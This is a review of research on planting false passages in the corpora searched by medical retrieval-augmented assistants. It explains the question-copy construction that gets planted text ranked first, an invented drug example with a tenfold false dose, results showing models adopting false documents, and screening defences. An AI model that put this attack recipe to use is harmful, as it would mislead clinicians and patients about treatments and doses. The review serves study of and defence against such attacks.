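# Planted falsehoods in medical question answering with retrieval

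## How medical assistants search for evidence, and where false text can enter

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches texts from a collection, and a language model then writes an answer with those texts in its input. Many medical assistants work this way. When a doctor asks about a dose, for example, the software finds passages in journal abstracts, guidelines or the patient's record, and the model writes a reply, usually with citations. This lets the assistant use evidence newer than the model, but it also makes the answers depend on whoever wrote the texts. Some texts may be false because of an attacker, fraud or error, and a handful among millions can be enough to change an answer.

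### From question to answer

The operator of a RAG system starts with a corpus, the collection of texts the system will search, and splits each document into passages, which the system stores and retrieves as units. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced MedRAG, an open toolkit that keeps each journal abstract whole but splits some 9,300 clinical review articles into about 301,000 passages, roughly 32 per article. A passage reaches the model without the rest of its document, so the text the model receives may lack a caveat that appears three paragraphs later.

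A component called the retriever then turns every passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the text. The retriever is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. Medical studies most often use MedCPT, a retriever that was trained on records of PubMed searches. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 papers and found that 28% used it.

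When a question arrives, the retriever embeds it too and gives each passage a score. The usual score is the inner product of the two lists: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. For a question q and a passage p, with f for the embedding and d for the number of entries,

s(q, p) = f₁(q)·f₁(p) + f₂(q)·f₂(p) + … + f_d(q)·f_d(p)

A high score means that the passage resembles the question in subject and wording. The formula does not account for whether the passage is true, when it was written, or who wrote it. Some systems add BM25, an older method that counts the words a passage shares with the question, or merge the rankings of several retrievers, but these methods also measure how well the passage matches the question.

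Finally, the system places the K highest-scoring passages in front of the question and sends both to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. K varies widely. MedRAG fetches 32 passages by default, and Kim and colleagues used 16. The generator does not receive passages ranked below K, so they cannot affect its answer.

### What the assistants search, and who can write to it

Medical systems mostly draw on the same few collections. The sizes below are those of the MedRAG copies.

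| Corpus | What it holds | Size in MedRAG | Who can add text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Abstracts of biomedical articles | 23.9 million abstracts | Authors whose article an indexed journal accepts; authors of some preprints |
| StatPearls | Review articles for clinicians | 9,300 articles | Clinicians who volunteer as authors, under editorial review |
| Textbooks | Standard works for medical students | 18 books | Authors under contract to a publisher |
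| Wikipedia | General encyclopedia | 6.5 million articles | Anyone, until another editor corrects it |
| Guidelines | Recommendations for care | Not included | Panels of professional societies and health agencies |
| Patient records | Notes, results, letters, messages | Not included | Hospital staff, outside clinics, patients through portals, note-drafting software |

PubMed matters most here because it is the largest and most widely useful medical source. It now holds over 36 million articles and gains about 2,700 a day, according to *Beyond text*, a study of retrieval from figures in papers. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, argue that an attacker could add false information to PubMed because it is publicly accessible. Anyone can search PubMed, but a person who wants to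 add an abstract generally has to get an article into a journal first. Xian and colleagues did not try that route and instead added their false documents to their own copy of about two million abstracts. Fraudulent papers do reach journals, so such an attack is possible, but it is harder than the argument implies.

Patient records are in some ways more open to false text than journals are. Dozens of people may write in one chart, and a growing share of the text comes from software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, warn that such notes may contain unsupported details if clinicians review them too quickly. An insider with access to a hospital's private collection can add false text directly, without publishing it in a journal. A general chatbot with web search searches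 the open web, where anyone can quickly publish a page.

### Why medicine adopted retrieval

Guidelines and drug information change faster than developers retrain models, and clinicians want to see the source of a recommendation. Retrieval seemed likely to help with both problems. The main evidence came in early 2024 from MedRAG, which improved accuracy by up to 18% over the same models without retrieval. This is a relative gain. GPT-3.5, which benefited most, rose from 60.69% to 71.57% on average across five sets of medical questions, or about eleven percentage points.

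Most of that rise came from two of the five sets, whose questions concern findings in the research literature. On one of these, PubMedQA, GPT-3.5 rose from 36.0% to 67.4%, and the retriever ranked the right abstract first about 80% of the time. GPT-3.5 gained less than three points on each of the three sets of examination questions, and GPT-4's scores fell slightly on all three. Retrieval therefore helped most when the corpus contained the answer and the search found it, and a planted falsehood exploits this same dependence on what the search finds in the corpus.

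Later evaluations are less favorable to retrieval. Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts judge answers to 200 questions, half of them from real patients. GPT-4o and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers with and without retrieval. On average, only 22% of the 16 fetched passages were relevant, and all 16 together covered a third of the statements that a correct answer needed. Retrieval lowered the factuality of answers by up to 6%. The models also drew on irrelevant passages nearly twice as often as on relevant ones, which suggests that generators don't reliably discard bad text on their own. Filtering the passages and rewording the query recovered much of the loss and on some tests produced clear gains.

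Systems that search guidelines for a defined task have done better. Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*. They report that retrieval raised accuracy from 71.1% to 92.1% in one guideline task and from 78.9% to 94.7% in another. Larger reasoning models benefited less consistently. These numbers warrant some caution because Patel and colleagues rated 25 of the 35 studies at high risk of bias.

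The systems described so far searched a corpus that the researchers controlled. Searches by current consumer chatbots are harder to observe. The best recent evidence comes from Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), whose *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* compares chatbots with Cochrane reviews, in which experts list the trials that meet set criteria on a clinical question. The researchers put questions from 20 reviews to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT with GPT-5.5. The reviews appeared in mid-2026, after the training data of all three chatbots ended. Each chatbot received each question four times in each of three voices (patient, clinician and researcher), with a request for primary studies only, for a total of 720 responses.

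An average response cited 39.2% of the studies that the Cochrane experts had included. The share was higher for assistants that listed more studies. ChatGPT listed about sixteen and reached 63.1%, Claude listed about twelve and reached 37.0%, and Gemini listed about four and reached 17.3%. Invented references had become rare. Among more than 7,600 citations, Liu and colleagues found 23 that matched no real publication, all from Claude. The problem now is which studies the assistants select. Of the 442 included studies, 114 appeared in no response, and repeated runs of the same question did not always cite the same studies.

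After Liu and colleagues adjusted for year, citations and open access, trial size was the only significant predictor of which studies the chatbots included. Each doubling of the number of participants raised the odds of inclusion by 50%. Small, obscure false reports might therefore be somewhat less likely to be included, but whoever fabricates a trial can also choose its sample size. It is unknown whether a large invented number would help, because sample size may be a proxy for prominence and the chatbots' ranking methods are proprietary. The comparison is also somewhat artificial, because the prompts forbade the chatbots to use reviews and guidelines, which few patients would do.

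### What a planted passage has to do

A planted passage is a false passage that someone deliberately adds to the corpus so that the retriever will fetch it for a chosen question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for success. Under the retrieval condition, the passage must score high enough to rank in the top K. Under the generation condition, the model must give the attacker's answer when shown that passage. Zou and colleagues built each passage from a copy of the question, to raise its score, and a short false text, to supply the answer. They added five passages per question to a corpus of 2,681,468 genuine ones. With Google's PaLM 2 as generator, 97% of 100 target questions received the attacker's answer. The figure fell to 3% when the passages contained only the question, although they filled the top five every time, and to 69% when they contained only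 the false text, because the retriever missed about half of them. The test favored the attack, since the system fetched five passages and the attacker had supplied five, leaving almost no true text among those the generator received. The questions also came from general collections, not medical ones.

Suppose that an invented drug, brelonaxine, treats chronic hives and that its correct starting dose is 5 mg once a day. A doctor asks for the starting dose in an adult with chronic hives, and the system fetches the top three passages. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries that can't be interpreted individually, but this example uses three, which loosely represent the drug, dosing and hives. The question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0.2). The corpus holds five genuine passages, and an attacker adds one that repeats the question and then gives the dose as 50 mg.

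| Passage | Embedding | Score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug label, dosing section: 5 mg once daily | (0.6, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.74 | 1 | 2 |
| Trial abstract: 5 mg against placebo in hives | (0.5, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.62 | 2 | 3 |
| Kidney disease: reduce the dose to 2.5 mg | (0.5, 0.3, 0.0) | 0.58 | 3 | 4 |
| List of side effects | (0.5, 0.0, 0.1) | 0.42 | 4 | 5 |
| Guideline on hives that omits the drug | (0.0, 0.2, 0.9) | 0.30 | 5 | 6 |
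| Planted passage: 50 mg once daily | (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.98 | – | 1 |

The label's score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The planted passage scores 0.98 because it contains the words of the doctor's question, which a label is not written to repeat. The planted passage ranks first and pushes the kidney warning out of the top three, so the answer may omit a true safety statement as well as include a false dose.

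The retrieval condition now holds, but the generation condition may not, because the generator receives one passage with 50 mg and two with 5 mg, and models differ in how they resolve such a conflict. An attacker who planted three such passages would take all three places and remove the conflict. Studies therefore need two measures, since planted passages may be retrieved often but rarely change the answer. The retrieval success rate is the share of targeted questions for which the planted passage is among the top K. The answer change rate is the share for which the final answer becomes the false one.

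### The case for calling medicine a high-stakes target

Researchers who study these attacks often pick medicine as the setting where they matter most. The evidence behind their reasons is uneven.

A tenfold dose can clearly injure a patient, but nobody has measured how often planted falsehoods cause harm. Patil and colleagues' opinion paper places dosing, diagnosis and treatment recommendations among the higher-risk uses of language models but has no injury data. Xian and colleagues counted fetched passages and Zou and colleagues counted changed answers, but neither group followed patients.

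The number of people who could see a false answer is easier to document. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians who volunteered to take part in January and early February 2026, according to The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*. The AMA's *Physician AI Sentiment Report* says nearly 40% use AI to summarise research and standards of care, the use closest to RAG, up 26 percentage points from 2024. The AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reports that 30% use AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and much of that text ends up in patient records that an assistant may later search. The survey's headline figure, 81% of physicians using AI in some form, is less certain, because EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* reports that 72% have at least one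 known use.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, according to its poll *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026). Monthly use is 29%, up from 17% in an earlier KFF poll, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media for health*. A Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025 found a lower figure, one in four. More than half of those users consult AI before or after seeing a doctor, who could correct a false answer. But among people who had used AI for health in the past month, 27% did not want to pay for a visit and 14% could not, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026), so the chatbot's answer may be the only one some of them get. These surveys do not distinguish chatbots that search from those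 that answer without searching, so their figures are an upper bound on exposure to planted passages.

There is much less evidence that medical questions are predictable. An attacker has to guess what users will ask, and Xian and colleagues hold that real medical queries follow "very standard patterns". To support this, they used GPT-4 to write 100 questions that doctors might ask, and passages planted for these questions ranked in the top two results about 92% of the time. This shows that the attack works on plausible questions, but finding out whether doctors and patients actually ask them would take a log of real queries. Xian and colleagues also found that planted passages are usually still retrieved when the question is reworded, so an attacker only needs to guess the question approximately. Still, patients leave things out, add their history and ask two things at once, and it remains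 an assumption that real queries follow standard patterns.

There is better evidence that false passages face weak competition, because the genuine passages fit the questions poorly. With Contriever, a general-purpose retriever, the five best textbook passages scored on average only about 15% to 28% of what the question scored against itself, going by the means that Xian and colleagues report. With MedCPT, a medical retriever, the range was about 45% to 69%. A passage that opens with a copy of the question therefore has a large advantage with either retriever, even in a large corpus, though the advantage is smaller with MedCPT. The low relevance that Kim and colleagues' experts found is consistent with this. Weak competition is more often explained by many medical topics having few passages, which seems likely for rare diseases and new drugs, but neither Xian and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues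 counted passages by topic.

Anyone can submit a preprint, a paper that authors post before peer review. Servers screen submissions but do not check the results. The risk this poses to an assistant depends on which documents it searches. A chatbot that searches the web can find a preprint soon after it appears. A system built on a fixed copy of PubMed abstracts may never contain it, and one limited to guidelines should not.

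The least supported reason is that readers defer to citations. Patil and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, among the risks of clinical use, but they do not measure it. The closest public figure comes from the earlier KFF poll, in which 56% of adults were not confident they could tell true from false in what chatbots told them. Low confidence might lead people to check more or to rely on whatever looks like a source. Researchers could test deference to citations directly by showing readers the same false dose with and without a reference and counting how many accept it in each case.

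## A test of biomedical search models with planted passages

Xian and colleagues at the University of Minnesota and Cisco Research tested how often retrievers fetch planted passages for medical questions. They posted the study in September 2024 and published a revised version at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2025. To make each passage, they copied a question, added mostly unrelated text, and put the result in the corpus. Averaged over 225 combinations of corpus, retriever, question set and added text, the planted passage ranked first or second for 84% of the questions. MedCPT, the retriever trained on PubMed searches, was no safer than a general-purpose one.

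### The attacker and the passages

Under the threat model, which defines what an attacker knows and controls, the attacker can add documents to the corpus, for example by creating a Wikipedia page or entering a fake patient in a database. The attacker can also query the retriever and see which documents and embeddings it returns, but cannot see or change its parameters. The attacker knows the target questions, or at least other questions with the same meaning.

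The attack needs less access than this. Each planted passage has the form

p = q ⊕ T

where q is the targeted question, T is the text that the attacker wants to bring before the generator, and ⊕ means that the second text follows the first. Nothing is optimised, so the attacker never has to look at an embedding. Zou and colleagues built their passages in the same way, but their added text always argued for a false answer to the question. Xian and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could attach any text at all, and they used five kinds. One gave the contact details of a made-up student and another a made-up diagnosis. The other three were false passages that Zou and colleagues' method had produced for general-knowledge questions, such as a claim that the Dutch wear purple on their national holiday. The researchers wrote three versions of each kind and averaged the results.

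They planted these passages in three corpora: about 126,000 textbook passages, 301,000 StatPearls passages and 2 million PubMed abstracts. They searched each corpus with MedCPT, the general-purpose Contriever, and SPECTER, which was built for scientific papers. The 7,663 questions came from five test sets, three based on medical examinations and two on the research literature. They report the retrieval success rate when two passages are fetched per question (K = 2), a strict standard for medicine, where systems often fetch 16 or 32.

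### Results by retriever

The table shows the retrieval success rates on the textbook corpus when the added text is the student's contact details. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Question set | Questions | Average length (tokens) | Contriever | SPECTER | MedCPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-US (examination) | 1,273 | 177 | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| MMLU-Med (examination) | 1,089 | 63 | 82% | 95% | 78% |
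| MedMCQA (examination) | 4,183 | 26 | 63% | 92% | 81% |
| PubMedQA (literature) | 500 | 24 | 80% | 92% | 98% |
| BioASQ (literature) | 618 | 17 | 62% | 98% | 95% |

Contriever did slightly worse than MedCPT on the two sets with the longest questions and much better on the other three. Over all 75 combinations per retriever, the average attack success rate was 77% for Contriever, 87% for MedCPT and 89% for SPECTER. These results show that a specialised retriever can't be relied on to keep a student's phone number out of the results of a search about drugs. They don't prove that biomedical training makes a retriever easier to fool, because the three models differ in more than their training texts.

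The kind of added text made little difference to Contriever or MedCPT. It mattered more to SPECTER, whose rate for MMLU-Med questions on the textbook corpus ranged from 75% to 95%. Counting only planted passages that ranked first lowered most rates by a few percentage points at most. MedCPT's rate on BioASQ, for example, fell from 95% to 91%. A smaller test on questions about Australian law gave rates between 78% and 92%, so the weakness is not limited to medicine.

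The PubMed results may be unreliable. For Contriever and MedCPT, more than 40 of the 50 PubMed figures match the StatPearls figures to the second decimal place, while for SPECTER only 5 of 25 do. Such close agreement is unlikely between two corpora that differ nearly sevenfold in size and hold different kinds of text, and the appendix does not explain it. The cause could be a copying error. Alternatively, if all the planted passages were in the corpus at once, a passage that missed the top two may have ranked below passages planted for other questions, which were the same in both corpora. But then SPECTER's figures should match too, and Xian and colleagues do not say whether they inserted the passages together. For now, the textbook and StatPearls results are the safer evidence, and 225 overstates the number of independent tests.

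### Why a copied question ranks so high

Xian and colleagues explain their results by a pattern that they call orthogonal augmentation. Two embeddings are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their inner product is zero. Suppose that the attacker adds the text T to the question q, and call the resulting change in the embedding v:

f(q ⊕ T) = f(q) + v

The planted passage's score for its question is then

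s(q, q ⊕ T) = f(q)·f(q ⊕ T) = f(q)·f(q) + f(q)·v

If v, the shift in the embedding caused by the added text, is nearly perpendicular to f(q), the last term is close to zero. The score then stays near f(q)·f(q), the question's score against an exact copy of itself.

The earlier example of brelonaxine, the invented hives drug, illustrates this. The doctor's question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0.2) and scores 1.04 against itself. Suppose an attacker takes a passage with the same embedding and adds a notice about hospital parking, which shifts the embedding by (0.3, −0.4, 0) to (1.1, 0.2, 0.2). The shift is perpendicular to the question because 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0. The planted passage therefore still scores 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.04, while the genuine drug label scores 0.74.

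Retrievers need not behave like this. If a retriever averaged the embeddings of the two parts, adding an orthogonal text would halve the score. Xian and colleagues joined MedQA questions to three sets of other texts and measured the resulting shift in the embedding with Contriever and MedCPT. On average, the shift was at an angle of 92.5° to 99.1° to the question's embedding and changed the score by less than 5%.

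The pattern is therefore an observation about these retrievers, not a mathematical result. Xian and colleagues state it for texts whose embeddings are nearly orthogonal to the question's. Their MedCPT figures don't meet that condition, since the added texts scored 70% to 95% of what the question scored against itself, yet the shift was still close to perpendicular. The pattern may hold more widely than they claim, for reasons that nobody has worked out. They also checked it on MedQA, where the attack almost never fails, so the check cannot explain why Contriever kept out the planted passage for nearly four in ten BioASQ questions.

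The other half of the explanation is that genuine passages lie far from the question, which makes them easy to outrank. With Contriever, the average angle between a question and its five best textbook passages was about 70° on every question set. With MedCPT, it was between 41° and 53°.

MedCPT was easier to fool on most question sets, although by this reasoning it should be harder, since its genuine passages come closer to the question. Question length may partly explain this. The attack's success rate against Contriever is mostly lower for shorter questions, falling from 100% at 177 tokens to 62% at 17, as one would expect if the added text outweighs a short question. MedCPT's rates show no such trend. Xian and colleagues suggest that the attack does well on PubMedQA because its questions are much longer than the others, but their appendix lists them at 24 tokens on average, among the shortest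 of the five sets.

### When the attacker does not know the exact question

Few users will type a question exactly as an attacker wrote it. Xian and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 reword the questions, then used the reworded versions to search for planted passages built from the original wording. They ran this test on the textbook corpus with three of the five question sets. The retrieval success rate ranged from 52% to 98% and was at least 80% in 32 of the 45 combinations.

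They call the loss slight, which is fair for MedQA and PubMedQA but not for MMLU-Med, where MedCPT's average fell from 82% to 65% and the other two retrievers lost about 12 points each. The test left out MedMCQA and BioASQ, the two sets where Contriever had been most resistant, so the effect of rewording on those shorter questions is unknown.

The rate of about 92% for questions that doctors might ask may overstate what an attacker could achieve against real users. GPT-4 modelled those questions on MedMCQA, and Xian and colleagues ran them with Contriever on PubMed. In the same set-up, the actual MedMCQA questions gave rates of only 61% to 66%. GPT-4's questions were much easier targets, perhaps because they were longer or more uniform.

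In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a question an attacker needs to guess to get a planted passage retrieved. They used SciFact, a set of scientific claims, mostly biomedical, with a corpus of 5,183 abstracts. For each of 162 longer claims, they planted five passages that contained only a few randomly chosen words from the claim. With two words, about a fifth of the claim's content words, a planted passage reached the top ten results for 40% of the claims. With four words, the share was 90%. The search system combined two older methods, BM25 and latent semantic analysis, and such a small corpus contains few passages that could outrank the planted ones. The results still suggest that an attacker who guesses the main terms of a question can often get a planted passage retrieved.

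### Screening documents before they enter the corpus

Xian and colleagues propose a filter that an operator could run on every new document. The operator first chooses the questions to protect and collects an anchor set, meaning clean documents that belong to those questions. From their embeddings the filter computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix S, which records how widely the embeddings spread in each direction. It then gives each new document x a squared Mahalanobis distance:

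D(x) = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

Ordinary distance weights all directions equally, while Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much the embeddings of clean documents vary in each direction. A modest difference therefore counts as large in a direction where they hardly vary. A planted passage differs from clean documents in such a direction, because its embedding points toward the question and theirs mostly do not.

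The matrix Σ is an adjusted version of S:

Σ = (1 − β)·S + β·(tr(S)/d)·I

Embeddings have hundreds of entries, so an anchor set of ordinary size has almost no measured spread in many directions. Dividing by those tiny values would make the distance unstable. The adjustment, called shrinkage, mixes in a small share β of the matrix (tr(S)/d)I, which has the same spread in every direction. Here tr(S)/d is the average variance over the d entries, and I is the identity matrix. The filter rejects any document that is farther out than 95% of the anchor set.

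With MedCPT and SPECTER, the Mahalanobis filter caught more than 98% of the planted passages, while a simpler filter that uses only the magnitude of the embedding caught fewer than half. With Contriever, the simpler filter did about as well as the Mahalanobis filter, because Contriever gives longer texts embeddings of greater magnitude. The Mahalanobis filter also removed more than 95% of passages made by Zou and colleagues' method. Its detection rate changed little with β, falling from 99% to between 95% and 98% when the researchers raised β from 0.001 to 0.2.

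These rates were measured under favourable conditions. The operator needs an anchor set for each group of questions to be protected so, like the attacker, they have to predict what users will ask. The operator also has to be sure that the anchor documents are clean, which is difficult because the medical literature already contains fraudulent papers.

False alarms are another drawback. A threshold at the 95th percentile rejects about 5% of genuine documents that resemble the anchor set. PubMed adds about 2,700 articles a day, so an operator who screened them all would have to discard or review at least 135 genuine ones each day. The number could be much higher, because articles on subjects outside the anchor set may also look like outliers.

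The most serious limit is that the attacker did not try to avoid the filter. Much of the added text concerned students, novelists and holidays, which seldom appear in medical documents. A false dose of brelonaxine, written in the style of a drug label, would be closer to the genuine text. An attacker who knew about the filter could also drop the copied question and accept a somewhat lower rank. Xian and colleagues did not test either change. *ProGRank* (2026), which proposes a rival defense based only on signals from the retriever, cites benchmark results in which many existing defenses are less effective against attacks that adapt to them.

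A cruder filter would reject any document that repeats nearly all the words of the question. Sung and colleagues tested one with their combined search system on SciFact and on NFCorpus, a set of short questions about nutrition and medicine. When set to reject documents containing at least 95% of the question's content words, weighted by rarity, the filter removed every passage that copied the whole question. It reduced the quality of ordinary searches only slightly on SciFact but halved it on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. NFCorpus questions have only two or three content words on average, so good documents repeat them too.

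### From a high rank to a false answer

Xian and colleagues tested only retrieval. No generator read the planted passages, so the study did not measure how often they would change an answer. Most of the added text had nothing to do with the question, so a generator might well have ignored it. For example, a contact card ranked second in the search results will not change a dose. The study shows that the retriever does not protect against planted passages, so any resistance has to come from the generator or from control over what enters the corpus.

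The retrieval rates might also be lower in a working system. Many systems split documents into passages, which can separate the copied question from the false text that follows it, and then use a second model, a reranker, to reorder the first results. Xian and colleagues tested neither step. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that existing attacks became far less effective after these two steps, but it also presented an attack designed for both steps that succeeded much more often.

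Corpus size also matters. Xian and colleagues lacked the computing power to search all 23.9 million PubMed abstracts, and the full collection would contain more genuine competitors for every question. *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (2026) tested a quite different kind of system and found that planted records were fetched more often as the number of genuine records fell. In Xian and colleagues' own tests, MedCPT's average success rate was 91% on the textbooks and 85% on the larger StatPearls corpus, which hints at the same effect. Searching all of PubMed would probably lower the rate further, but a corpus twelve times as large adds few competitors on a subject with only a handful of papers.

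### Newer retrievers

The three retrievers in the study date from 2020 to 2023. Developers have since built stronger ones from large language models, and the 2026 evidence on whether these are safer varies by attack.

The most encouraging results come from *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026), which tested attacks on eight retrievers using 50-token passages. A program with full access to each retriever's parameters tuned the passages, token by token, to score highly for a whole cluster of training questions. The resulting passages look like gibberish in several languages. The researchers added 50 of them to corpora of millions of documents and counted how often at least one reached the top 20 for new questions. This happened for 89% to 99.5% of questions with Contriever, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.3% to 11% with Qwen3, a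 retriever built on a large language model, and none with another, GTE. Passages tuned against one retriever almost never worked on a different one.

This attack is much harder than copying a question, because each passage has to be retrieved for questions the attacker has never seen. A model that resists it may still retrieve passages written for a known question. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested a different attack, using finance questions, on eight retrievers with 110 million to 8 billion parameters, some of them proprietary, and found that the stronger ones were no more resistant.

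Two studies come closer to Xian and colleagues' method. Sung and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with BGE-small, a compact neural retriever, and planted five copies of each question, each with an instruction to the generator. At least one copy reached the top ten for every SciFact claim and for 98.8% of the NFCorpus questions. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, planted passages that opened with the question and a false answer, and compared 432 configurations on general-knowledge questions. The chance of fetching a planted passage was 4 percentage points lower with a BGE retriever than with BM25, and 17 points lower with a retriever that follows links between related documents. Fetching five passages instead of two raised the chance by 9 points.

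None of these studies attacked MedCPT or any other biomedical retriever, and no other 2026 study appears to have done so. Replacing MedCPT with a newer general model may still be sensible for accuracy. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3 scored an estimated 61.7 out of 100 for ranking quality on biomedical searches, against 49.6 for Contriever. Better genuine results also make it harder for a planted passage to rank highly, but nobody has yet measured whether they would outrank one that contains the user's own question in a medical corpus of realistic size.

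## What one false document does to a health answer

Xian and colleagues measured whether planted passages reach the generator. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave documents directly to the model, without a search, and measured how they changed its answers. When asked whether common treatments work, GPT-4.1 was right 88.9% of the time with no document, 98.2% with a true one and 4.4% with a false one written for the test. Adding a true document alongside the false one restored some of the lost accuracy.

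### Questions with known answers

The questions and the genuine documents come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search-engine evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, 2021) describes 50 questions about everyday treatments, such as whether to put ice on a burn. The treatment helps in half of the questions and doesn't in the rest, and the organisers took the right answer to each from a source they considered credible. The documents are web pages from an April 2019 crawl. NIST assessors had time to judge pages for 35 of the questions. They judged how useful and credible each page was and whether it supported the treatment, without consulting the official answer.

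The previous year's collection covers COVID-19. Its documents come from news published in the first four months of 2020 (Clarke, Rizvi and colleagues, 2020, *Overview of the TREC 2020 Health Misinformation Track*). Every question had the form "Can X Y COVID-19?", where X is a treatment and Y is a verb such as "prevent" or "cure", according to the instructions for assessors (TREC, 2020).

Amirshahi and colleagues kept the questions that had at least one helpful and one harmful document, which left 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on general treatments. A helpful document agrees with the official answer and a harmful one contradicts it. The researchers used up to ten of each per question, 422 helpful and 296 harmful documents in total. For the general questions, they chose only harmful pages whose credibility the assessors had rated good or excellent, so those results apply to convincing errors, not typical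 bad web pages.

A search engine can return harmful pages even without an attacker. In the 2021 evaluation, the results of a plain BM25 search were slightly closer to the ideal ranking of harmful pages (0.144) than to that of helpful pages (0.122), where 1 is a perfect match.

The researchers added six kinds of false document that language models had written for an earlier study, and asked each question in three ways. Suppose brelonaxine, the invented hives drug, does nothing for asthma. The neutral version asks whether brelonaxine can treat asthma. In the consistent version, which leans toward the right answer, the user has heard that it can but doesn't believe it. In the inconsistent version, the user's doctor has said that it can, and the user asks how it works. For treatments that do work, the researchers swapped the wording of the last two versions.

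Six models answered the questions: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Haiku and three open models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Phi-4 and Llama 3 8B. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified each answer by whether it presented the treatment as effective, and an answer counted as correct if this stance matched the official one. GPT-4o-mini classified the answers again as a check. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.90 on the COVID-19 questions and 0.82 on the general ones. This agreement is high, but both classifiers are language models and may make the same mistakes. The researchers did not compare them with human readers.

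### Answers based on a single document

The table shows the share of correct answers to neutral questions. Each row except the first gives the model one document at a time.

| Document in the prompt | GPT-4.1, general | GPT-5, general | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Genuine, helpful | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Genuine, harmful | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
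| Harmful document, rewritten in another style | 60.7% | 55.9% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| Harmful document, paraphrased | 62.9% | 57.7% | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| Helpful document with its facts inverted | 34.5% | 37.1% | 78.8% | 82.9% |
| New, modelled on harmful documents for other questions | 20.5% | 25.3% | 59.6% | 73.6% |
| New, modelled on harmful documents for the same question | 6.1% | 6.5% | 39.9% | 59.1% |
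| New, written from scratch for a given wrong answer | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

Guessing would give about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so GPT-4.1's rate of 4.4% suggests that it nearly always adopted the document's position. Some of the failures may have been answers that took no side, which the study does not count separately. With documents written from scratch, the other four models scored between 0.4% and 2.2% on the general questions.

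Amirshahi and colleagues think these documents are strong because a model writing from scratch can produce more fluent arguments and cover more ground than one reworking a harmful page. Another likely reason is that a document written for one question states its false answer plainly, while a web page may mention the treatment only in passing.

Neither reason explains why rewritten and paraphrased versions of harmful documents did less damage than the originals. The rewriting may have softened the false claims. The mix of questions also differed, because the researchers used one machine-written document of each kind per helpful document, which gave more weight to questions with many helpful documents.

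Every kind of false document did less damage on the COVID-19 questions than on the general ones. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that developers paid special attention to COVID-19 in post-training, the tuning that follows a model's initial training, because misinformation about it was so prominent. Accurate text about COVID-19 treatments was probably also much more common in the training data than accurate text about duct tape for warts, one of the general topics. Knowledge may explain part of the difference for some models, since Phi-4 answered 95.3% of the COVID-19 questions correctly without a document but only 66.7% of the general ones. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 did about equally well on both sets without a document. The collections also hold different kinds of documents. Running the test on the same model before and after post-training would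 show whether the post-training explanation is right.

### Questions that assume an answer

The wording of the question affected accuracy even without a document. On the general questions, GPT-4.1 was right 92.5% of the time with consistent wording, 88.9% with neutral wording and 66.7% with inconsistent wording. A patient who already believes in a useless remedy may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks an open question. But the gap between neutral and inconsistent wording is only six of the 27 questions, so its size is uncertain.

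A harmful document lowered all three rates, to 50.9%, 37.7% and 32.6%, while a helpful one raised them all to at least 93%. When given a false document written from scratch, GPT-4.1 was almost always wrong, no matter how the user phrased the question.

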